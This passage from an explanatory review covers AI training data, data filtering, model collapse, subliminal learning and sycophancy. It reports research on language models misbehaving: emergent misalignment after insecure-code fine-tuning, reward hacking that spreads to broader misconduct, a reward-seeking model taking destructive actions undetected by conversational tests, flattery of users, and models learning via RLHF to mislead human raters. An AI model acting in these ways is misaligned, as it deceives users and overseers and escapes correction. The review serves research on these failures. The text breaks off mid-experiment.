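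The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could have effects that these tests miss.

The filtered models were especially resistant to deliberate retraining. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and a few hundred steps usually undo the safeguards that developers add after pretraining. The filtered models still lacked most of the knowledge after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. A determined group could train for longer, but it would first have to collect enough suitable text.

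When given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. An additional safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of such material helped, but no combination of defences withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. Teaching the models false biology did not help and often raised their scores.

Filtering has worked less well for conduct. Two other teams removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise scientific facts because each appears in only a few documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. A model may even need to train on text about bad behaviour to recognise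 and avoid it.

The experiment with writing about AI only partly fits this. Before post-training, removing that writing lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 44.7% to 30.9%. But once the researchers had added good examples, filtering made little further difference. With the prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate after post-training was 7.3% with the filter and 9.3% without it.

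### Bad characters in human text

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its conduct in general. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned several models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen programming model with 32 billion parameters.

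Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on secure code, and on insecure code in answers to users who wanted it for educational purposes. Neither dataset made the models hostile. The second result is more revealing because those models still learned to write flawed code. Whether a model became hostile depended on what the code implied about its writer.

One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, because knowing who is speaking makes text easier to predict. Post-training then selects some of these characters, or a mixture of them, to serve as the assistant. Minder and colleagues built their method on this idea, which they call the persona selection model, after a 2026 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues.

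A made-up example shows how quickly evidence about a character can build up. Suppose 1% of the writers in a model's training text are malicious. A malicious writer plants a hidden flaw in half of the programs they write for other people, and everyone else makes such a mistake in one program out of 200. After one flawed program, the chance that the writer is malicious is

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 50%

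After two flawed programs by the same writer, the probability that the writer is malicious is about 99%. But if the user asked for flawed code to show to a class, both malicious and honest writers would supply it, so the flaws aren't evidence of which kind of writer produced them. A model trained on thousands of unexplained flaws could therefore adopt a malicious character and respond to everything else as that character would.

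Studies of models' internals give this explanation some support. Minder and colleagues cite work that identifies character traits with particular directions in a model's internal activity and finds that these directions play a part in emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* gives a simpler explanation, in which narrow fine-tuning wears away the effects of earlier safety training. In both accounts, a model can turn hostile even if the new training data contains no hostile answers, because it learned such answers earlier.

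Human text therefore supplies models with bad characters as well as good ones, and adding more good ones has not solved the problem. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### From reward hacking to other misconduct

Betley and colleagues changed their models' conduct by fine-tuning them. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in November 2025 that RL can produce a similar change. They described ways to cheat to the models, in extra training documents or in the prompt, and then trained them by RL. Models that learned to earn rewards by cheating also became misaligned in other ways. Because the models had already read how to cheat, the study doesn't show whether a system that learned only from experience would change in the same way.

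When the training instructions permitted the model to exploit the scoring, it still learned to do so, but its other behaviour worsened much less. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. It resembles the case of the user who wants flawed code for teaching, because permitted cheating is not a sign of bad character.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether developers could get the same protection from pretraining-style text, without changing the instructions in every later training task. They added documents to a model's midtraining that presented reward hacking as acceptable, then trained the model by RL on tasks with exploitable scoring. The documents led the model to describe reward hacking favourably and approve more of its own hacks, but it still became strongly misaligned in other ways. Changing the instructions prevented this misalignment in the same setting.

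Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create new associations but struggle to replace existing ones. The model already associated cheating with bad behaviour, probably because people write disapprovingly about cheats in the text it was trained on. A system that had never read human text would presumably lack this association, and might cheat without becoming hostile. But if Byrnes is right about agents trained purely by RL, such a system would not be kind in the first place.

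Misconduct of this kind can also stay hidden in conversation. Baines and colleagues describe another Anthropic experiment, from 2026, in which researchers deliberately trained a model to seek reward. The model took destructive actions to get reward, but tests limited to conversation did not distinguish it from a normal model.

### Values that change over time

Most of these methods are meant to make a model keep the values its developers chose. If those values are mistaken, a method that works would preserve the mistake. *ProgressGym* (2024), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, addresses the concern that AI systems trained on present-day values will reinforce those values in their users, and so lock in moral errors that later generations might have corrected.

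Suppose 60% of people hold some moral view, and developers train an assistant to give the answers that most people prefer. The assistant then always expresses the majority view. If it persuades one in ten of those who disagree before each new round of ratings, the majority grows to 64%, then 67.6%, then 70.8%. The ratings seem to show growing agreement, even though nobody has offered a new argument.

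*ProgressGym* provides nine centuries of text and 18 language models representing different periods for studying changes in human values. Its three tasks require an AI system to keep up with values as they change, predict how they will change next, and limit the feedback between its own values and those of its users. The project's simplest methods either keep updating a model as new evidence about people's values arrives or extend past trends into the future.

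Historical text can show how stated values changed, but researchers still have to decide which changes count as progress. Someone who extended the moral trends of a bad decade would have predicted a worse one, and would have needed some other standard to recognize it as worse. The surviving text also leaves out most of the people whose treatment later generations came to see as wrong, because for most of those nine centuries few people could write.

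A model that can revise its values is also easier to corrupt. The early comments that Minder and colleagues added to pretraining text made a model's values harder to remove. This helps if somebody tries to retrain the model to do harm, but a mistaken principle in the constitution would be just as hard to remove.

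## Where training text comes from, and what machine-written text does to it

The experiments on conduct worked because the researchers knew what was in their training text and could add or remove documents. Most of that text came from the web, as does most of the text used to train larger models. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, has copied hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008, and research groups filter its copies into datasets such as C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Silver and Sutton's first premise is that useful text of this kind is running out. Whether that is true depends on how much text exists, how much of it the owners let developers use, and how much of the newer text was written by people.

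### How much public text is left

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, started from the number of pages in Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying these central figures gives

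250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

The published median is a little higher, at 510 trillion, because Villalobos and colleagues ran simulations in which each figure could vary. The 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this uncertainty is about the size of Google's index, which might contain from 100 billion to 1,200 billion pages.

They then made two adjustments. First, much web text is too poor to help a model, and they judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of it after removing duplicates. Second, training a model on the same text several times can help as much as having up to about five times more text. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting it three times gives 306 trillion. Their estimate of the usable stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

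To find out when developers would use all of it, they projected the size of training datasets in two ways. The largest known datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and datasets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, 10 trillion becomes about 330 trillion in four years. The other projection starts from computing power. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and the most efficient use of computation is about 20 tokens per parameter. A training run with C operations therefore needs

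D = √(20C/6)

tokens. For C = 5 × 10²⁸, a level they expected in 2028, D is about 400 trillion. The combined forecast gives 2028 as the median date and an 80% chance that it falls between 2026 and 2032.

Developers often depart from this efficient ratio. A small model costs less to run than a large one, so a company with many users may prefer to train a smaller model on more text, a practice known as overtraining. If developers trained on five times the efficient number of tokens per parameter, they would use up the stock by 2027. Meta trained Llama 3-70B on about ten times the efficient number.

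In 2022, Epoch predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Villalobos and colleagues later pushed that date back because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than books and scientific papers, and that training on the same text more than once does little harm. Each finding increased the estimated stock by a factor of roughly two to five. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how well developers can use existing text, which may change again.

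Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, similarly estimates that there are between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of public human text and that training datasets grow by a factor of 2.7 each year. It concludes that the largest training runs could use all of this text before 2030.

Paying people to write more training text would be expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Social media and messaging apps contain perhaps two quadrillion tokens, but training on private messages would gravely violate their writers' privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. *AI in 2030* suggests that images, audio and video could multiply the stock of training data by ten or more, if models learn as much from them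 as from text.

The same report predicts that model-generated data will allow training runs to keep growing. It cites an estimate that the reasoning stage of DeepSeek-R1 used only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, and that the model generated trillions of tokens in its attempts at those problems. So public human writing may plausibly be running out, but that doesn't mean training will run out of data.

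### Which sites permit AI training

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens includes pages whose owners don't want AI companies to use them. Owners can say so in a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers (programs that automatically copy web pages) that should stay away from all or part of a site. The file has no legal force, but the major search engines respect it. Owners can also forbid crawling or AI training in a site's terms of service.

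For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that traces the origins of AI datasets, audited about 14,000 of the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They used archived copies to track each site's rules month by month from 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site as restricted if its robots.txt file fully blocked the crawler of at least one of seven organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl.

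Restricted sites accounted for about 1% of the tokens in the three datasets in mid-2023, and 5% to 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sites, the share rose in a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. News sites changed most, with nearly 45% of their tokens restricted, up from 3% a year earlier. A developer who respects these rules will therefore collect less news and forum discussion, and relatively more text from shops and company websites.

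Restrictions on crawlers began to rise just after OpenAI and Google introduced crawler names that site owners could block without disappearing from search results. Some owners may have objected earlier but had no convenient way to say so. Owners also have to block each crawler by name, which favours companies they haven't heard of. On the largest sites in C4, owners blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of tokens, Anthropic's from 13.3% and Meta's from 4.1%.

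Terms of service are stricter, restricting the use of 45% to 55% of all tokens in the three datasets, and they often contradicted the same site's robots.txt file. Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore such terms, although an owner might be able to enforce them in court. The share of text closed to AI training is therefore about 6% if only robots.txt counts and about 50% if terms of service count, but developers still have the copies they already collected.

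More recent figures count websites rather than tokens. Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, examined 11,100 popular pages for its *State of Web Access 2026* and found that 12.7% of the sites name at least one AI crawler in a blocking rule. This figure isn't directly comparable with those from the earlier audit, because one large news site can contain more text than thousands of small ones.

Individual works can carry their own signals too. *How do data owners say no?* (2025) looked for them in DataComp, a collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, and estimated that at least 122 million of them (about 1%) include some form of copyright notice. But most people who post a picture online add no notice, so its absence is weak evidence of what they would want.

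### Whose writing the web contains

The web is also an uneven sample of human writing. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, while Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, accounts for only about 0.2%. Even within English, some countries supply far more text than others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) estimated that 51% of the pages in C4 were hosted in the United States. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted only 3.4% as many.

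Filters can make the imbalance worse. To exclude pornography and abuse, C4's makers removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues found that this filter removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% of those in white-aligned English. It also removed ordinary writing, including pages about gay and lesbian people.

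Most of the text is also recent. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 92% of C4 was written in the decade before its collection in 2019. The 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English used to train talkie, the historical model described earlier, are about one two-thousandth of the 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web. A model trained on ordinary web text therefore learns mainly from the opinions of the last 20 years, often including recent opinions about earlier centuries.

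A later audit of almost 4,000 text, speech and video datasets by the Data Provenance Initiative found that the number of languages had grown, but their relative representation had barely improved since 2013. Developers can partly compensate by giving rarer languages more weight or by translating English text, as NVIDIA did for South Asian languages. Translation adds vocabulary and grammar, but the subjects and opinions still come from English-speaking authors.

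Website owners have been publishing machine-translated text for years. Brian Thompson and colleagues found in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) that machine translations make up a large share of the web text in languages with little content of their own. A developer who collects text in one of these languages may therefore be collecting mostly the output of older translation programs.

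### How much of the web machines wrote

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, language models have added original text to the web as well as translations. Graphite, a marketing company, ran 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl through a commercial detector. It reported in 2025 that about half of newly published articles were mainly machine-written, and that this share had stopped growing in 2024.

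Such a figure depends on the detector's errors. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share f of human articles and misses a share m of machine-written ones. If it flags a share q of all articles, the true share of machine-written articles is

p = (q − f) / (1 − f − m)

Graphite found that the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6% of articles Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. At those rates, if the detector flags 50% of articles, about 48% are machine-written, so the errors barely change the estimate. But the detector may do worse on text from other models or text that somebody has edited. If it missed 30% of machine-written articles and still flagged 50% of all articles, the true share would be about 70%.

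False alarms matter more when machine-written text is rare. If the same detector flagged 5% of a collection, the formula would give a true share below 1%. A developer who deleted everything it flagged would throw away about five human articles for every machine-written one.

Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated the share of machine-written text in whole collections rather than classifying single documents. They based their estimates on how often words that models overuse appear. They estimated that by late 2024, models had written or substantially edited about 18% of the text in a set of consumer complaints and up to 24% in corporate press releases. These figures are lower than Graphite's, but they concern different kinds of writing.

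None of these studies measures how much of the text developers train on is machine-written. Machine-written articles are often low-quality marketing pages, which quality filters may remove. A developer can also use crawls that predate ChatGPT, but these contain nothing about events since 2022.

### What records of origin are for

No detector can reliably identify machine-written text, so the surest way to know who wrote something is to record it at the time. Provenance records also help people remove harmful material. In 2023, researchers at Stanford found links to child abuse images in LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of image addresses. Because the collection listed where each image came from, its makers could remove more than 2,000 of the links and publish a corrected version. Records can also show whether a test's questions were in a model's training data, which would make its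 score meaningless.

Records of where training text came from can help explain a model's behaviour. Luo and colleagues, for example, traced leaks of later information in their 1913 model to misdated library volumes. Records also help determine who gets paid. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement paid about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, and the parties needed a list of those works to distribute the money.

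Few developers publish such records voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The developer must name the large public datasets it used and disclose whether it used licensed data, customers' data or text from other AI models. It must also list the websites that supplied the most scraped text, which for large companies means the top 10% of sites by amount of content, and explain how it respected content owners' opt-outs.

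The template doesn't require developers to list individual works, so a novelist can't use the summary to find out whether a model was trained on a particular book. Developers also need only give dataset sizes as broad ranges. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could not begin enforcing it, including through fines, until 2 August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

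In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could train a model using only text with a known and permissive licence. They collected 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, government documents, old books and computer code. They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters on it, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models did about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained with similar amounts of computation but on much unlicensed text.

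The models trained on licensed text were good at academic subjects and programming but weaker at everyday common sense, probably because the collection has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies. They also did worse than newer models of similar size trained on many times more text. At 4 bytes per token, the collection's 8 terabytes is about 2 trillion tokens, less than 1% of the estimated usable stock. Documented text is enough to train a small, competent model, but far too little for the largest ones unless something multiplies it.

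### What happens when a model trains on its own output

The obvious way to get more text is to have a model write it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested this with a small language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers call this decline model collapse.

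The cause is easiest to see in a model with only two parameters, such as a bell curve of people's heights. Each generation draws 100 heights from the previous curve and fits a new curve to them. The 100 heights always lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so the new curve tends to be slightly too narrow. Its expected variance is 1 − 1/100, or 99%, of the previous curve's. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

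Most runs keep less variance than that, because the average includes a few runs where the variance happens to grow. In a typical run, only about 13% of the variance is left. The centre of the curve also wanders, since each generation inherits the previous one's errors and uses no new data from real people.

Rare cases disappear first. If one person in 1,000 has a certain condition, a sample of 100 people has less than a 10% chance of including anyone with it. If the sample includes no one with the condition, a model that copies the sample's frequencies gives it a probability of zero, and later models trained only on that model's output can't recover it. In text, the equivalent would be an unusual fact or a minority opinion.

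But the calculation assumes that each generation throws away all earlier data. If every generation instead adds its 100 heights to a growing pool that still includes the first 100 real ones, and fits the new curve to the whole pool, the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/(100t²) in generation t. These losses shrink so quickly that the expected variance never falls below about 98% of the original. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found the same contrast with small language models trained on children's stories, which got steadily worse when new data replaced the old but not when the data accumulated.

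The web resembles the second case more than the first, because old human pages mostly remain available in archives. But the pool keeps growing, and a developer with a fixed budget can read only part of it. If machine-written text grows fastest, a random sample contains less human text each year. *Neon* (Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk, 2026) reports, summarizing earlier results, that mixing real and generated data makes models settle at a somewhat lower quality instead of getting worse indefinitely.

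Checking the output before training on it also helps, within the limits of the checker's knowledge described earlier.

*Neon* uses the damage from training a model on its own output to improve the model. Alemohammad and colleagues briefly trained image generators on their own pictures, which made them worse, and then moved every parameter the opposite way. If the training had lowered a parameter from 5.0 to 4.8, they might raise it to 5.2. One of the best existing generators improved from 1.28 to 1.02 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, with 0.36% more computation. They explain that generators usually favour typical pictures, so training on their own output exaggerates this tendency and reversing the change corrects it. They tested only images, but language models often favour typical output too.

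### Larger language models and their own text

Shumailov and colleagues' model had only 125 million parameters. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with Olmo 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, each model generated one billion tokens and then trained on them, with no original text mixed in. The smaller model's average score on six standard tests fell from 59.9 to 58.6, and the larger model's fell from 65.3 to 63.6.

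The decline was small but consistent. Starting each passage with 64 tokens of real text slowed the decline in the smaller model but didn't stop it. Keeping only the passages that were most or least predictable to the model didn't raise the score above its starting point. The researchers found no consistent link between how varied the generated text was and how well the models scored, so they attribute the decline mainly to the text's poor quality. GPT-4o picked the original training text over passages from the smaller model's third round in 98% of comparisons.

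To rule out a fault in the training settings, the researchers also trained the models on one billion tokens of real text. With text from Olmo's midtraining stage, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 59.9 to 60.6, while the larger model's stayed at 65.3. Another control run raised the smaller model's score to 66.3, above the larger model's, but the same text didn't improve the larger model, so the 66.3 is hard to believe.

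Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-training works, people have designed a process that brings in intelligence from outside. Their experiment shows only that the simplest process fails. A method called Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining has since given better results without using a stronger model as a teacher.

In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find pairs of related documents in the training text, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements it. They train a model to write the second document when given the first. The model then writes new documents based on documents from the whole collection, and a fresh model trains on both the real and the new ones.

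The experiment compared three ways to use the same amount of training computation. One model was trained on about 20 passes through a limited collection of text. Another was trained on fewer passes through that collection, along with the new documents. A third had access to far more real text. The table shows each model's average accuracy on six question-answering tests.

| Model and training length | Limited text, reread | Limited text plus new documents | Much more real text |
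|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 47.7% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 55.4% | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 58.3% | 59.6% | 60.6% |

The new documents thus provided 42% to 58% of the benefit of more real text. In the longer runs, though, "much more" meant about ten times as much unique text, not the intended 20, because the researchers didn't have enough. When the 3-billion-parameter model was tested on predicting unfamiliar web text after the longer run, the new documents gave only about a sixth of the improvement that real text did.

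The method kept the real text in the mixture, which may be why it succeeded where Nakamura and colleagues' models declined. It also learned how one document relates to another, which ordinary pretraining misses. This fits Finzi and colleagues' argument that more computation can extract more structure from the same text. The baseline was rereading the same pages 20 times, which is a poor use of computation, so the method would help less where real text is still plentiful.

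The new documents were less accurate than the real ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used automated fact-checking and found errors in 15.1% of the documents from the short run and 8.7% of those from the longer one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. In one example, the model turned a forum post complaining that a San Diego café had good beans but didn't know how to make espresso into an article that called the café a stand-out with amazing baristas. A model can score better on tests after training on such text, but anyone who took the article for a real review would be misled.

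### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Machine-written text can also pass on traits that no reader would notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told the model GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They kept only answers that were correctly formatted lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on about 10,000 of them. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

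Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers started with a model that, like those of Betley and colleagues, had become hostile after fine-tuning on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output and trained another model on the remaining numbers. That model gave hostile or dangerous answers to roughly 10% of ordinary questions, while models trained on numbers from a normal model almost never did.

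The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points. For example, numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass its preferences on to a Qwen model. This suggests that the numbers have no hidden meaning that any reader could learn to decode. Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the models' shared parameters.

Suppose a simple model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. Its preference for owls is a + b, and the numbers it writes depend only on a. Training a teacher to prefer owls raises both parameters to 1. Training a student with the same starting parameters to copy the teacher's numbers raises a to 1 and leaves b at 0, so the student's preference for owls rises to 1, half the teacher's level. In a different model, the numbers might depend on a parameter unrelated to owls, and copying them would not change the preference for owls.

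Cloud and colleagues prove a general version for small changes. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's parameters, and let J describe how the model's outputs on the training examples respond to a small change in each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces this difference moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that direction and the teacher's change is

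Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. So whatever the examples are about, copying the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, and it usually moves it closer. The proof covers one small step, while the experiments used much longer training.

Models that write training text often share a starting point with the models trained on it. For example, a company may have one version of a model write examples for another version of the same base model, then filter out anything objectionable. If the first version has learned to exploit its rewards, the filtered examples could still pass on some of that tendency. The risk from this mechanism is much lower if the text comes from an unrelated model, or if the new model starts from fresh random parameters. A provenance record for machine-written text should therefore name the exact model that wrote it and that model's base model,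 because readers can't identify either from the text.

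## What human feedback adds and where it misleads

Models now write much of the text they train on, but developers still rely on people to judge the results. Human feedback adds most where no program can check an answer. A reader can judge whether a letter of condolence is kind or whether an explanation suits a twelve-year-old, but a unit test can't. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT experiment, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on worked examples and human feedback to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But raters can only reward what looks good to them, so they may reward a wrong answer that looks right.

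### How comparisons become a reward

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. Developers usually connect the scores to raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) over all comparisons. If raters compare answers A and B many times and choose A in a fraction p of the comparisons, this average is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A is p. The learned gap between A's score and B's is then ln(p / (1 − p)).

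Suppose raters choose a flattering wrong answer over a correct one 55% of the time. The gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2, which correctly reflects the raters' near indifference. But the next stage of training maximises the score. If a model writes four answers, each equally likely to be flattering or correct, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, it will be flattering unless all four are correct. All four are correct only one time in 16, so the developer keeps a flattering answer 94% of the time.

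Reinforcement learning has the same effect. With a KL penalty of strength β, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.2/β). If the two answers start out equally likely, the model flatters 55% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.1 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.02. The gap might even be due to chance, since 100 comparisons of two equally popular answers often split 55 to 45.

The answers in this example differ only in flattery and correctness, but real answers differ in many ways. Raters may reward a truthful answer more for its clarity than they penalize it for contradicting the user. The size of the problem therefore depends on what raters reward in practice.

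### Do raters reward flattery?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, such as praising poor work or agreeing with a false claim. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They often abandoned correct answers when the user asked if they were sure, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

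To find out whether raters encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset of human comparisons. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness. A logistic formula that weighted each feature then predicted the raters' choices correctly about 71% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so the 55% in the example above is realistic.

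"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored an answer that agreed with the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. That comparison favored the agreeing answer, which was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no reasons. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably on harder misconceptions.

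Agreeing with a user is not always a fault, since the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid as well as how far each answer agreed with it. They applied the grader to three datasets of human comparisons:

| Dataset | Who compared the answers | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
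|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Paid annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, and it was often strongest where the user was right. But excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets. That corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.36, larger than the one in the example, so training hard on this preference could have a strong effect if nothing else in the answers counteracted it.

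The datasets also differed in how often raters preferred agreement with invalid claims. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. Meta created Community Alignment, and some of the researchers behind it also worked on this comparison, but the ranking of the datasets held with two other graders. How much raters favor flattery evidently depends on who they are, what they are asked to judge and which conversations they see.

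### Sycophancy before any ratings

Many researchers blame human ratings for sycophancy without checking whether the model was already sycophantic before it was trained on them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user argued back. Another gave the model a user's background and opinions, then measured how often it took the user's side. The third measured excessive validation in personal advice.

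After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the opinion test, even the base models took the user's side about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. A base model continues text plausibly, and a person who has just described their politics usually goes on to express opinions that fit them.

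For one of the three models, Olmo 3, the largest increase on that test came after the preference stage. It took the user's side 81.8% of the time before its final stage of RL and 93.5% after it. That stage used verifiable rewards, but a language model also scored open-ended replies, so the verifiable rewards may not have caused the increase.

These results are weaker evidence about human raters than they seem. These models' developers mostly used other AI models, not people, to produce the preferred and rejected answers. AI assistants also wrote many of the worked examples for fine-tuning, and earlier human ratings had shaped some of those assistants. Still, dropping human ratings would not eliminate sycophancy, because pretraining text and worked examples can also produce it.

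### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, showed how user ratings can go wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the version released on 24 and 25 April flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

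The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The same thing happens in the worked example when the other qualities of an answer no longer offset a small preference for flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. In its first statement, which a user reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has not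 published an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up reward from that of the other changes.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Besides flattering raters, a model can exploit what they fail to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Both tasks have known answers, so the researchers could check whether people's beliefs were true.

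They trained the first model with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming they had too few human ratings, so they imitated the raters. In a pilot study, people had tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple inputs. Programs had about 34 unit tests on average, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest and 0 otherwise, to match how little people had tested. This score matched people's judgements almost as well as one person's judgements matched another's.

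The researchers then hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering and 10 students who knew Python. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgements. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RL.

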